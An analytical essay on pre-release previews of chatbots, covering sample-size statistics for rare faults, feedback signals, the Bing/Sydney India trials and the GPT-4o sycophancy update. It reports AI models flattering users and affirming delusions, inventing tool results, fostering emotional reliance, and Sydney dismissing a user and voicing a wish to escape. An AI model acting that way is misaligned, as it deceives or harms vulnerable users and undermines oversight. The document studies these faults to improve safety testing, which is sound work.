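In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. A preview would therefore need about 35,000 replies for a 95% chance of including at least one such reply. 700 testers would be enough if each received 50 replies.

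Medical researchers use the same rule in reverse. If n patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups, which limits what a small preview can rule out. If none of 5,000 testers encounters a fault, it probably affects fewer than 1 in 1,600 people like them. But if only 60 of those testers are over 70, it could still affect 5% of people that age. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any "zero events" result to ask how long the study lasted and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

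One case may not be enough, because a single odd reply is easy to dismiss. When Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. A 95% chance of ten cases takes about 15.7/p turns, roughly five times as many as for one case. This table applies both rules to the rates they measured in real use of GPT-5.4:

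| Fault | Cases per 100,000 turns | Turns needed for one case | Turns needed for ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating something as true after reasoning that it isn't | 322.3 | 930 | 4,900 |
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 206.8 | 1,450 | 7,600 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 32.1 | 9,300 | 49,000 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 58,000 | 302,000 |
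| Giving unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 81,000 | 424,000 |

A hundred testers could encounter a made-up tool result within a day or two, but the faults most likely to kill someone are much rarer.

### Measuring a change

Often a developer already knows about a fault and wants to find out whether the new model has it more often, which requires a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller that was to include 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the researchers could have concluded that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they also followed patients who had not taken it.

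With two groups of equal size, the number of turns needed in each is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two fault rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% of turns with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. To detect a rise of that size, a developer would need

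n = 7.85 × (0.00049975 + 0.00069951) / 0.0002² ≈ 235,000 turns in each group

That is about 55 times the number of turns needed to see one such reply from the new model. Detecting a rise half as large would take nearly four times as many turns.

In its own comparison, OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm for each kind of content and did not correct for testing several kinds. This lowers the requirement to about 185,000 turns per group, but a developer that checks ten kinds of content should expect about one false alarm. That is a sensible trade for an early warning, because spending some staff time on a false alarm is better than exposing the public to a rise that the test missed.

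A preview has no built-in comparison group, and ordinary users of the old model are a poor substitute because they didn't volunteer. The developer could give the old model to a random half of its volunteers, though that half might reasonably feel cheated.

### Turns from the same person

Both calculations treat every turn as independent, which is unrealistic. Someone who asks for erotic fiction once will probably ask again, so 50 turns from one person are less informative than one turn from each of 50 people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample by a "design effect":

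design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of turns per user and ρ is the correlation between turns by the same user. With 50 turns per user and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. The requirement rises from 235,000 turns to about 812,000, or about 16,000 users in each group.

When a fault is rare, a correlation of 0.05 between a user's turns means that the fault clusters strongly within users. If one of a user's turns contains the fault, each of the others has about a 5% chance of containing it, which is 100 times the ordinary rate of 0.05%.

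For sensitive subjects the correlation may be higher still. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, but only 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If every user sent 25 messages a week, the 0.15% would have averaged five such messages each, which implies a correlation of about 0.17. These figures cover what users wrote rather than the model's errors, but a model can mishandle a subject only when it comes up.

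Clustering also limits how much a developer can learn from heavy users. With a correlation of 0.05, a tester who sends 50 messages provides about as much information as 14 independent turns, and one who sends 100 provides about as much as 17. The limit is 20, however many messages a tester sends. Doubling the number of testers therefore helps much more than persuading existing testers to send twice as many messages.

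### Waiting for testers to report

So far the calculations assume that the developer notices every fault. If it relies on testers to report them, the number of reports it can expect is

expected reports = testers × rate among ordinary users × relative presence × chance of a report

"Relative presence" means how common the affected people are among testers, compared with how common they are among ordinary users. Suppose that a preview has 5,000 testers and that a fault affects 1 in 1,000 ordinary users. The affected people are only 0.3 times as common among the testers, and one in ten of them reports the problem:

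5,000 × 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.15

The chance of receiving at least one report is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%. If the developer received no reports, took that as a good sign, and released the model to 500 million people, the fault would affect 500,000 of them.

These inputs are illustrative, and a developer would have to estimate its own. The assumed chance of reporting is not especially pessimistic, though, given how few Firefox testers answered even a short survey. In drug safety, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes multiplying the observed cases of a side effect by up to ten to account for unreported cases.

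| Change to the preview | Expected reports | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 14% |
| Twice as many testers | 0.3 | 26% |
| Affected people as common among testers as among users | 0.5 | 39% |
| Developer learns of eight cases in ten | 1.2 | 70% |
| Both of the last two changes | 4 | 98% |

The chance of a report is the input most worth improving, because a developer can raise it without recruiting more testers or knowing in advance whom the fault will affect. The developer can search testers' conversations automatically, if they agree, or ask every tester a few specific questions each week. It would need 100,000 testers to get a 95% chance of one report through recruitment alone.

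Automatic searches produce false alarms, however. If testers produce 250,000 turns and one in 10,000 is faulty, there will be 25 faulty turns. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns will add about 2,500 false alarms, so staff will read about 100 harmless replies for each bad one. Staff may also disagree about which replies are bad. OpenAI found that clinicians judging ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

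### Faults that take time to appear

A developer can get more turns by running a preview for longer or by recruiting more testers. But a fault that takes three weeks to develop won't show up in a one-week preview, however many testers there are.

People also use a new model differently in the first few days. They try riddles, repeat requests that the old model failed, and see what they can make the new one say. This fades as they return to their ordinary work. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's faults for two weeks, starting seven days after its release, so they probably missed most of this early experimenting. They also found that a typical fault's rate varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments to the models' instructions, but a developer that runs a preview for only one week could still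 easily choose an unrepresentative one.

People find new uses for a product over months. Six months after signing up, people send ChatGPT about 50% more messages a day and use it for nearly twice as many kinds of work, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). This delay matters most when previewing a new kind of product, since people testing an update to a familiar chatbot already have habits.

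Some faults appear only late in a long conversation, so testers who start a new conversation for each question will never see them. OpenAI tests for these faults separately, using long conversations it selects because the model is likely to fail in them. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in such conversations.

Faults involving stored memory may take longer to appear. For example, a chatbot that saves facts about its users might mention an old illness in a conversation about holidays, but only after it has saved enough about the person. Testers who use their normal accounts bring their saved memories with them, but if the developer gives them fresh accounts, a short preview will reveal little about memory.

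Emotional reliance develops even more slowly. Suppose signs of it appear after three weeks, and 5,000 testers join evenly over a four-week preview. Only the 1,250 who join in the first week will be in the preview long enough to show them, and if half of those testers lose interest, 625 remain. If none of the 625 show signs of reliance, the 3/n rule excludes only rates above about 1 in 200. OpenAI's estimate for heightened emotional attachment, 0.15% of users a week, is less than a third of that rate.

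Replaying old conversations may not reveal the slow harms that a short preview misses. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 replies per 100,000 that encouraged harmful reliance, but the actual rate was 32.1. The cause is uncertain. Their method replayed only one reply at a time, while reliance grows over many, but simulating several turns in early experiments brought no meaningful improvement. A developer that cares about slow harms probably has to follow the same people for months, which means continuing after general availability.

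### An example: users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By September 2026, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the rates have stayed the same, about 700,000 people a week are in the first group and 1.5 million in the second, with some overlap. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change substantially, because small differences in method have a large effect on such low rates.

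Among 5,000 representative testers, seven or eight would show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a given week. If such people are only 0.3 times as common among volunteers, the number falls to about two. The developer then needs to know how often the model would respond badly to them. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated grading found that OpenAI's new GPT-5 model fell short 9% of the time. That is a pessimistic figure for ordinary conversations, because OpenAI chose the test cases to be hard. Assuming one conversation per person, the preview would produce

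5,000 × 0.0015 × 0.3 × 0.09 ≈ 0.2 bad responses a week

There is an 18% chance that testers will receive at least one bad response in a week. If they report one in ten, the developer has about a 2% chance of hearing of any. At the same failure rate, about 135,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users would receive a bad response. The developer would need about 74,000 testers for a 95% chance of at least one bad response during the week, reported or not. A second week would help less than the first, because some of the same people would be in crisis in both.

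The difficult conversations are a far more efficient test. The previous GPT-5 model complied with OpenAI's standards in 77% of them, compared with 91% for the new one. By the formula for comparing two rates, about 100 conversations per model are enough to detect a difference that large. The developer can run them before anyone in distress uses the new model, and can find out whether it is worse before deciding to release it, though not how often it will fail in ordinary use.

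### What a small preview can find

A small preview works best for finding faults that are common, appear quickly and are obvious to users. The table covers a preview with 5,000 testers over four weeks.

| Fault | Would the preview find it? | What else the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rambling or badly formatted answers | Yes, probably on the first day | Nothing more needed |
| Invented tool results, in about 1 reply in 500 | It would contain many, but testers may not notice them | Search the conversations automatically |
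| A rise in disallowed content from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns | Probably not | Replay past conversations, or run a large A/B test |
| Growing emotional reliance | Probably not | Follow users for months after release |
| Bad responses to people in crisis | Probably not | Test difficult conversations with clinicians' help |
| A disaster once in ten million conversations | Almost certainly not | Red teaming, and statistical forecasts |

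The rarest faults are also beyond deployment simulation. OpenAI doesn't expect its version to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Researchers can estimate some of these risks without waiting for them to occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model that gives harmful answers more often, then mathematically correcting the results to estimate how often the original model gives them.

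In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that each question would produce a harmful answer, even when most of its answers were harmless. They measured how the highest chance rose as they added questions, then extended the trend to much larger sets of questions. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

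This method assumes that questions in the small sample resemble those that people will ask later. Jones and colleagues suggest that beta test data can partly meet this requirement, although requests will still change over time. A preview could therefore help a developer forecast a rare fault that no tester encountered.

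## Weighing what testers report

Even with plenty of suitable testers, a preview can fail if nobody at the company notices what they report and acts on it. Microsoft released a chatbot that users had already complained about, and the executive in charge didn't know about the complaints. When OpenAI released one, the people deciding on the launch knew of their expert testers' doubts but put more trust in a favourable experiment.

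### Five kinds of feedback

| Signal | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, such as a thumbs up or down | Finding common faults that annoy people | The reason for the click, and faults that users enjoy or don't notice |
| Side-by-side choices between two answers | Finding out which answer people prefer, even when both are good | Anything that develops over a long conversation |
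| Usage, such as messages sent and return visits | Seeing what people do, including those who never give feedback | Whether they benefited |
| Written reports | Learning about a fault that nobody had listed | People who lack the time, language or confidence to write |
| Expert impressions | Noticing small changes in behaviour | How common the changes are, and how much ordinary users would mind |

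Ratings are easy to collect, but an average can hide a serious fault. In February 2023, after the first week of its Bing chatbot preview, Microsoft reported a 71% thumbs-up rate for the AI answers. If one rated answer in 100 insulted the user, and every insulted user clicked the thumbs down, approval would fall only from 71% to 70.3%. A developer would need about 65,000 ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, by the formula for comparing two rates.

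Flattery is harder to catch because it can raise the average approval rate. If one answer in 100 praises a dangerous plan, and 90% of the people who receive that answer click the thumbs up, approval rises to 71.2%.

When people choose between two answers to the same question, a habit of rating everything generously no longer affects the result. But they may still choose the answer that looks better or agrees with them. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), Anthropic found in 2023 that models trained to imitate human preferences sometimes favoured well-written flattery over a correct answer. The researchers used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that lava is the only danger in a volcanic eruption.

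Usage is the most ambiguous signal. People may send more messages because a model is helpful, because they have to repeat their questions, or because they have come to depend on it. Microsoft was pleased that Bing's users asked several questions per session and mentioned that a few chats had lasted two hours, but the long chats turned out to be the ones in which Bing misbehaved.

Ratings, choices and usage all depend heavily on how much people like a model. If a fault makes the model more likeable, all three will probably improve together, and a developer that treats them as independent evidence of improvement will be overconfident.

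Written reports and expert impressions can correct for this, because a person can explain that an answer was pleasant but wrong. But they only help if someone takes them seriously. A customer-service worker may not recognise a report of a new kind of fault. Experts' impressions are easy to overrule because they come from a few people and, as OpenAI acknowledges, involve "judgment and taste".

### Bing Chat and the trials in India

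Microsoft began testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India in late 2020, using older language models. Digital Trends also reported tests in Indonesia.

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained about the chatbot Sydney on Microsoft's public support forum. It had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot called Sofia, Mollman reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023). When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." In another reply, quoted in Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023), it said, "I do not need or want your feedback." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they resembled replies other users received three months later.

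Another user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The Microsoft representative answering questions there seemed not to know what the complaint was about and asked, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

On 7 February 2023, eleven weeks after Gupta's post, Microsoft launched the new Bing as a limited preview with a waitlist and planned to expand it to millions of people within weeks (Microsoft, 2023). By then the chatbot ran on several technologies, including OpenAI's GPT-4, as Microsoft (2023) explained that April.

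Testers in more than 169 countries used the preview of Microsoft's new Bing in its first week. Microsoft's post on what it had learned, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that Bing could become repetitive in chats of 15 or more questions, or answer in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft suggested that this happened because a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it.

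Microsoft was probably right that the problem was uncommon, but an uncommon problem can still be serious. In one long conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. The newspaper put the story on its front page. Microsoft then limited each conversation to six turns, well below the length at which it had noticed trouble.

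The preview did some good, since it exposed the fault within days and Microsoft set a limit before opening the chatbot to everyone. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But users in India had apparently found such problems the previous year.

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, was unaware of this. On 19 February he wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data company Nomic, drew attention to Gupta's post. Parakhin later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases. Microsoft said publicly that lessons from the Indian tests had informed the new preview, but did not comment when Mollman asked about Gupta's exchange.

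Parakhin's mistake was to treat silence as evidence that the chatbot worked. How much silence is worth depends on how likely a complaint was to get through. If nobody reports a fault that doesn't exist, the chance that a fault exists after a period of silence is

P(fault | silence) = P(fault) × P(silence | fault) / [P(fault) × P(silence | fault) + 1 − P(fault)]

Suppose Microsoft had put the chance of a serious fault at 50% before the trial. If a fault had only a 14% chance of producing a report that reached the team, as in the earlier example of a preview with 5,000 testers, a year without complaints would lower the chance of a fault only to 46%. If a fault had a 98% chance of producing such a report, a year without complaints would lower it to about 2%. Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts. That seems fair, but Microsoft could have told its forum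 staff that a test was under way and where to send complaints about it.

### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the companies set up its processes in 2021, and it reviewed powerful new models before their first release or their use in other products.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose (2024) that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He had heard that the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely, and that the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the chatbot more widely.

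Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Shaw confirmed that Bing had run a "small flight" (a test on a limited group of users) with some results from an early version of GPT-4. Shaw added that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but gave approval later. A syndicated copy of the article in the NZ Herald includes only the denial.

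Roose wrote that Microsoft had confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, but the statements he reports from Shaw cover the test and the missing review, not whether the board had received reports of strange behaviour or how it responded. The evidence on those points is Kokotajlo's second-hand account. It is also unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4, since Sydney had used older models and the GPT-4 test was small. If Kokotajlo is right, however, some warnings reached the safety board while Parakhin believed there had been none.

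Other warnings may have gone unheeded. OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft about the risks of putting unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023), which relied on a Wall Street Journal report. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval.

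Shaw's correction, as Roose quotes it, doesn't explain why the review was missing. Microsoft's staff may have thought that a small test didn't count as a release. If so, this was an early case of the problem seen with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where what a company called a release affected when it did its safety paperwork. Either way, the users in India were using the same model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

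OpenAI had much better information before it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause was partly how OpenAI used feedback during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

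OpenAI then judged the update partly by the same kind of clicks in its A/B test. A model trained to win approval was likely to do well on such a test, so the good result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

The offline tests also looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included a rule against sycophancy, but nobody had listed it as something for expert testers to look for. Some of these testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

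A few experts had vague misgivings about an OpenAI update that had good test results. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users who had tried the model liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the results over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

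By then users had shared alarming examples. Georgetown Law describes a user who told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. It replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user talked to the model for an hour and reported that it began insisting the user was a messenger from God.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts. Georgetown Law went further, writing that OpenAI had released the update "despite recognized issues". That criticism is slightly unfair, because OpenAI does not suggest that any tester had identified flattery as the problem. The testers' doubts were also easier to interpret afterwards. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it doesn't report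 how often experts had found the earlier ones slightly off. If they said this about every update, OpenAI could not have stopped every release.

OpenAI could, however, have looked into what the testers meant. A delay of a few days would have done OpenAI little harm compared with the risk of changing the behaviour of a product that 500 million people used each week. It could have turned the testers' unease into a test by writing a set of prompts in which a user proposes something foolish. If the old model approved of 20% of the foolish plans and the new one approved of 50%, about 36 prompts per model, which one person could write in an afternoon, would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

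A slower rollout might also have reduced the harm. OpenAI took two days to give the update to everyone, and needed about two more to see the problem. If it had stopped at 1% of users for the weekend, about five million people would have been using the model instead of 500 million. But to find the fault, OpenAI would have had to read what those users wrote, because the averages from its earlier A/B test with ordinary users had not revealed it.

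### Whether an alpha would have caught the flattery

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add the opt-in alpha "in some cases".

Volunteers would probably have noticed the flattery, which was common and obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days of the release. Alphas tend to attract regular users who remember the previous version. These volunteers would also have known that they were testing a new model, so they would have been more likely than users in an A/B test to ask what had changed and write it down.

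Even a small number of written complaints would have been noticeable. If one in 20 of 5,000 volunteers had found the model too flattering, and one in ten of those had written to OpenAI about it, OpenAI would have received 25 complaints about the same fault. Those complaints could easily have been lost in a thumbs-up average, especially if the other 4,750 volunteers liked the new personality.

But volunteers enjoy praise as much as anyone else. The users in the A/B test liked the model, and volunteers who are fond of ChatGPT might have liked it even more. Flattery is also hard to recognise when you are the one being flattered. Someone told that their business idea is brilliant may believe it until they learn that the chatbot has praised everyone else's idea too. Volunteers who report privately to the company can't make that comparison. Public release makes it easy because people share screenshots,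 as they did with Google's AI Overviews after a year of testing in Search Labs.

The people at greatest risk might not have complained, because a person with delusions may be grateful to a chatbot that confirms them. An alpha would probably have included few such people, and they might have rated the model highly.

A short alpha could have missed the slower effects too. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, OpenAI blamed itself for relying too much on short-term feedback and not accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A volunteer who enjoys compliments on the first day may be tired of them by the tenth, and an alpha that ends sooner would not show the change.

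An alpha of a week or two would probably have produced clear complaints about flattery, because the fault was so common. It is less certain that those complaints would have stopped the launch. OpenAI had already decided that the numbers mattered more than a warning from people it employed to spot such problems, and volunteers would only have added similar warnings. The promise to let qualitative evidence block a launch was therefore more important than the promise of an alpha, which helps only if the company is willing to act on what testers write.

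Outsiders can't easily tell how OpenAI has used alpha testing. It did not specify which updates would get an alpha or commit to publishing what testers found, so it could run the alphas it promised without leaving any public record. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes after the GPT-4o episode and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

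On 24 September 2025, some ChatGPT users saw a section called "alpha models" in the model menu. TestingCatalog (2025) reported that it contained two experimental agents, "Agent with truncation" and "Agent with prompt expansion". They soon disappeared, and their release seemed accidental. OpenAI evidently called some unfinished models inside ChatGPT "alpha", but it is unclear from the menu whether they were for volunteers, staff or somebody else. OpenAI also seems to have been testing new ways to carry out tasks, which is different from asking volunteers whether an update has spoiled ChatGPT's personality.

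### A procedure for handling reports

Before a preview opens, the developer should write down the faults it fears most, with an example of each. It can start with behaviour its own rules forbid, complaints about earlier versions, and its staff's worries. OpenAI would have found sycophancy in at least two of these places. A written list also makes it harder to explain away a bad result when everyone is looking forward to the launch.

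The developer should then ask testers about each fault instead of waiting for them to mention it. It also needs checks that catch faults testers don't notice or don't mind.

| Feared fault | Question for testers | Check that doesn't depend on their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Did the model agree with anything you thought was wrong? | Give the old and new models the same foolish plans and count how often each one objects |
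| Hostility in long chats | Did any conversation become unpleasant, and how long had it lasted? | Run conversations of 20 or more turns with a provocative user |
| Invented facts | Did you check an answer and find that it was false? | Ask staff to verify a random sample of answers |
| Emotional reliance | Do you now talk to the model about things you used to discuss with other people? | Search long conversations for signs of reliance, with the testers' permission |

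Direct questions about flattery lead people to see more of it than they otherwise would. The developer can allow for this by asking a group that uses the old model the same questions. If 12% of that group say the model agrees too much and 30% of the new model's testers do, the question can't explain the difference. The developer should ask again after a week or two, when the novelty has worn off, and also contact testers who have stopped using the model.

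One named person should have the power to stop the launch, and should have to read the serious reports from testers and give a written reason for going ahead. When a group decides, each member can assume that someone else has looked into the testers' doubts. OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to release the GPT-4o update, and three months later Georgetown Law was still asking who had been accountable for authorising it.

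That person shouldn't also be responsible for meeting the launch date, and should make the final decision on tests as well as launches. The Deployment Safety Board was of little use in India because Microsoft was able to start its test without the board's review. A technical lock that keeps a new model away from outside users until the named person approves would be more reliable than a rule that busy engineers might overlook.

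A single person with the power to stop a launch can also be too cautious or wrong. Weak reasons for doing so will be easier to spot if the developer has agreed on exit criteria, the conditions for ending a preview. Senior managers might keep the right to overrule the decision, provided they do so under their own names.

Finally, the developer should log every serious report and what became of it. Each entry should include the conversation, the exact model version, the date, the employee investigating it, and the eventual decision with its reason. Anyone who might receive a complaint, including forum staff, should be able to add an entry. Recording the version would have settled whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Keeping the conversation, if the tester agrees, helps to separate real faults from hoaxes. The AI researcher Gary Marcus at first suspected that Gupta's post was a fake, and Microsoft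 was in the best position to check.

A large preview may produce thousands of reports, and staff can't investigate them all with equal care. They can use software to group similar reports, then read the most serious ones first, even if few people sent them. They should also read a random sample of the rest, in case the software doesn't recognise some kinds of fault.

After several releases, a developer can also use its log to judge how much weight a tester's unease deserves. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that expert testers feel uneasy about 90% of the faulty updates. If they also feel uneasy about half of the good ones, an update that worries them has only a 17% chance of having a serious fault. If they feel uneasy about just one good update in 20, the chance is 67%. A developer has to record its testers' doubts about every update, including the ones that turned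 out fine, to find out which figure is closer for them.

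## Ending a preview: promotion, extension or withdrawal

A developer can end a preview by promoting the model to general availability or withdrawing it, or can extend the preview to learn more. The developer should write down the criteria for each outcome before the preview opens, while nobody knows which results will be inconvenient.

Developers publish little about their own criteria for ending a preview, but Google's migration guide advises customers on when to switch from one Gemini model to another. Google recommends first checking that the code still works, then testing answer quality offline, then checking that the product can handle heavy traffic, and finally trying the new model on real users. It advises switching once the new model does at least as well as the old one. If the results with real users differ greatly from the offline results, Google recommends writing a new offline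 test that covers the gap and repeating the process. A developer could apply the same standard to its own previews.

### What exit criteria should contain

Thresholds for known faults are easy to get wrong. For example, if the rule is to launch when tests show no significant increase in a fault, a new model will nearly always pass a small test. Suppose a developer gives the old and new models 100 foolish plans each, and each model approves of 20. The true approval rate could still have risen by as much as 11 percentage points.

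A better rule starts with the largest rise the developer would accept, say five points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' approval rates and each model receives n plans, the plausible range for the change is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

With 1,000 plans per model, and an old model that approves of 20%, the range leads to one of three decisions:

| New model's approval rate | Plausible change, in points | Decision |
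|---|---|---|
| 21% | −2.5 to +4.5 | Promote, because the whole range is below five |
| 25% | +1.3 to +8.7 | Extend, and test more plans |
| 30% | +6.2 to +13.8 | Withdraw, because the whole range is above five |

The criteria also need to set a minimum amount of use. If 3,000 people use the model for four weeks and none of them encounters a particular fault, the 3/n rule suggests that the fault affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar people over that time. The developer should count only testers who are still using the model at the end of the period.

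Every serious report should be resolved before launch. The developer has to define "serious" in advance, for example as anything that could have caused an injury, lost someone money or data, or involved an action the user had not authorised. Staff can close a report once they have fixed the fault and checked the fix, or have shown that the model wasn't responsible. The person in charge should also be able to close a report by giving a written reason, because otherwise one mistaken or malicious report could block a launch indefinitely.

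The system card and the list of known faults should describe the version about to launch. A change log, like the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), helps readers find what the developer has revised. The criteria should name the person who decides, set a deadline, and specify what happens if that person misses it.

### A worked set for a chatbot update

Imagine that a company opens an opt-in alpha of a chatbot update on 1 March, with 5,000 volunteers. It might write down these criteria:

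| | Promote | Extend by two weeks | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of 1,000 foolish plans | Rise clearly below five points | Too close to tell | Rise clearly above five points |
| False statements in 1,000 ordinary answers, checked by staff | Rise clearly below three points | Too close to tell | Rise clearly above three points |
| Exposure | 3,000 people for four weeks, including two weeks on the launch version | Too few people, or a recent change to the model | Still too little after two extensions |
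| Serious reports | None unresolved | Staff are investigating or fixing one | Staff confirm a serious fault and can't fix it |
| Documents | System card matches the launch version | Card is out of date | Card is still out of date after two extensions |
| Decision | Head of safety, by name, signs on or after 29 March | Head of safety gives a written reason | Nobody has signed by 26 April |

The company launches the update only if the update meets every condition in the "Promote" column. If any entry under "Withdraw" applies, the company withdraws the update and volunteers go back to the old version. Otherwise, it extends the preview, at most twice.

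The numbers are somewhat arbitrary, and the limit could reasonably be four points instead of five. But a limit set in February is harder to change than one set in late March, when everybody has seen the results. The company should keep the 1,000 plans away from the people training the model, who could otherwise teach it to object to those plans while it still flatters users about everything else.

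A stronger objection is that an update may miss one threshold and still be better overall. A new version might respond much better to people in crisis but also be slightly more flattering, and keeping the old version would then do more harm than launching the new one. The head of safety could reasonably launch it anyway and explain the decision publicly.

### Whether the launched model is the one people tested

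Testers' feedback applies to the version they used, but by launch the developer may have trained the model further, rewritten its system prompt or added safeguards. The developer needs to record which snapshot (a fixed version of the model), system prompt and settings the testers used.

Customers can't always tell which snapshot they are using, even when the name contains a date. In April 2025 Google began charging for a preview named gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, after the March version of the model. According to its release notes, Google pointed this name to the May version on 6 May and to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro on 26 June. The name therefore worked as an alias, and a programmer who changed nothing used three different models in less than three months.

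A "latest" alias can switch customers to a preview model, as happened on 21 January 2026 when Google pointed gemini-pro-latest to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Google had promised to email customers two weeks before such changes, but according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, it clarified in July 2026 that this applies only to breaking changes. A model can start giving different answers without breaking any code, so customers may now get no warning.

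In *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a customer reported that the model had become less consistent at classifying batches of 33 short audio clips, even though the settings had stayed the same since April. The customer asked whether Google had replaced the model under the same name. Google's document *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* listed February 2026 as the latest update, which suggests that it hadn't, but the customer had no sure way to check.

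How much a developer should test again depends on what it has changed:

| Change since the preview | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Further training, even a little | Everything, with a new period of exposure |
| System prompt | Tone, flattery, refusals and long conversations |
| Filters and other safeguards | Attacks, and harmless requests that the filter might block |
| Tools or memory | Every task that uses them, including attacks through outside content |
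| Default settings, such as how long the model reasons | Quality and known faults, on a sample of ordinary requests |
| Price or label | Nothing |

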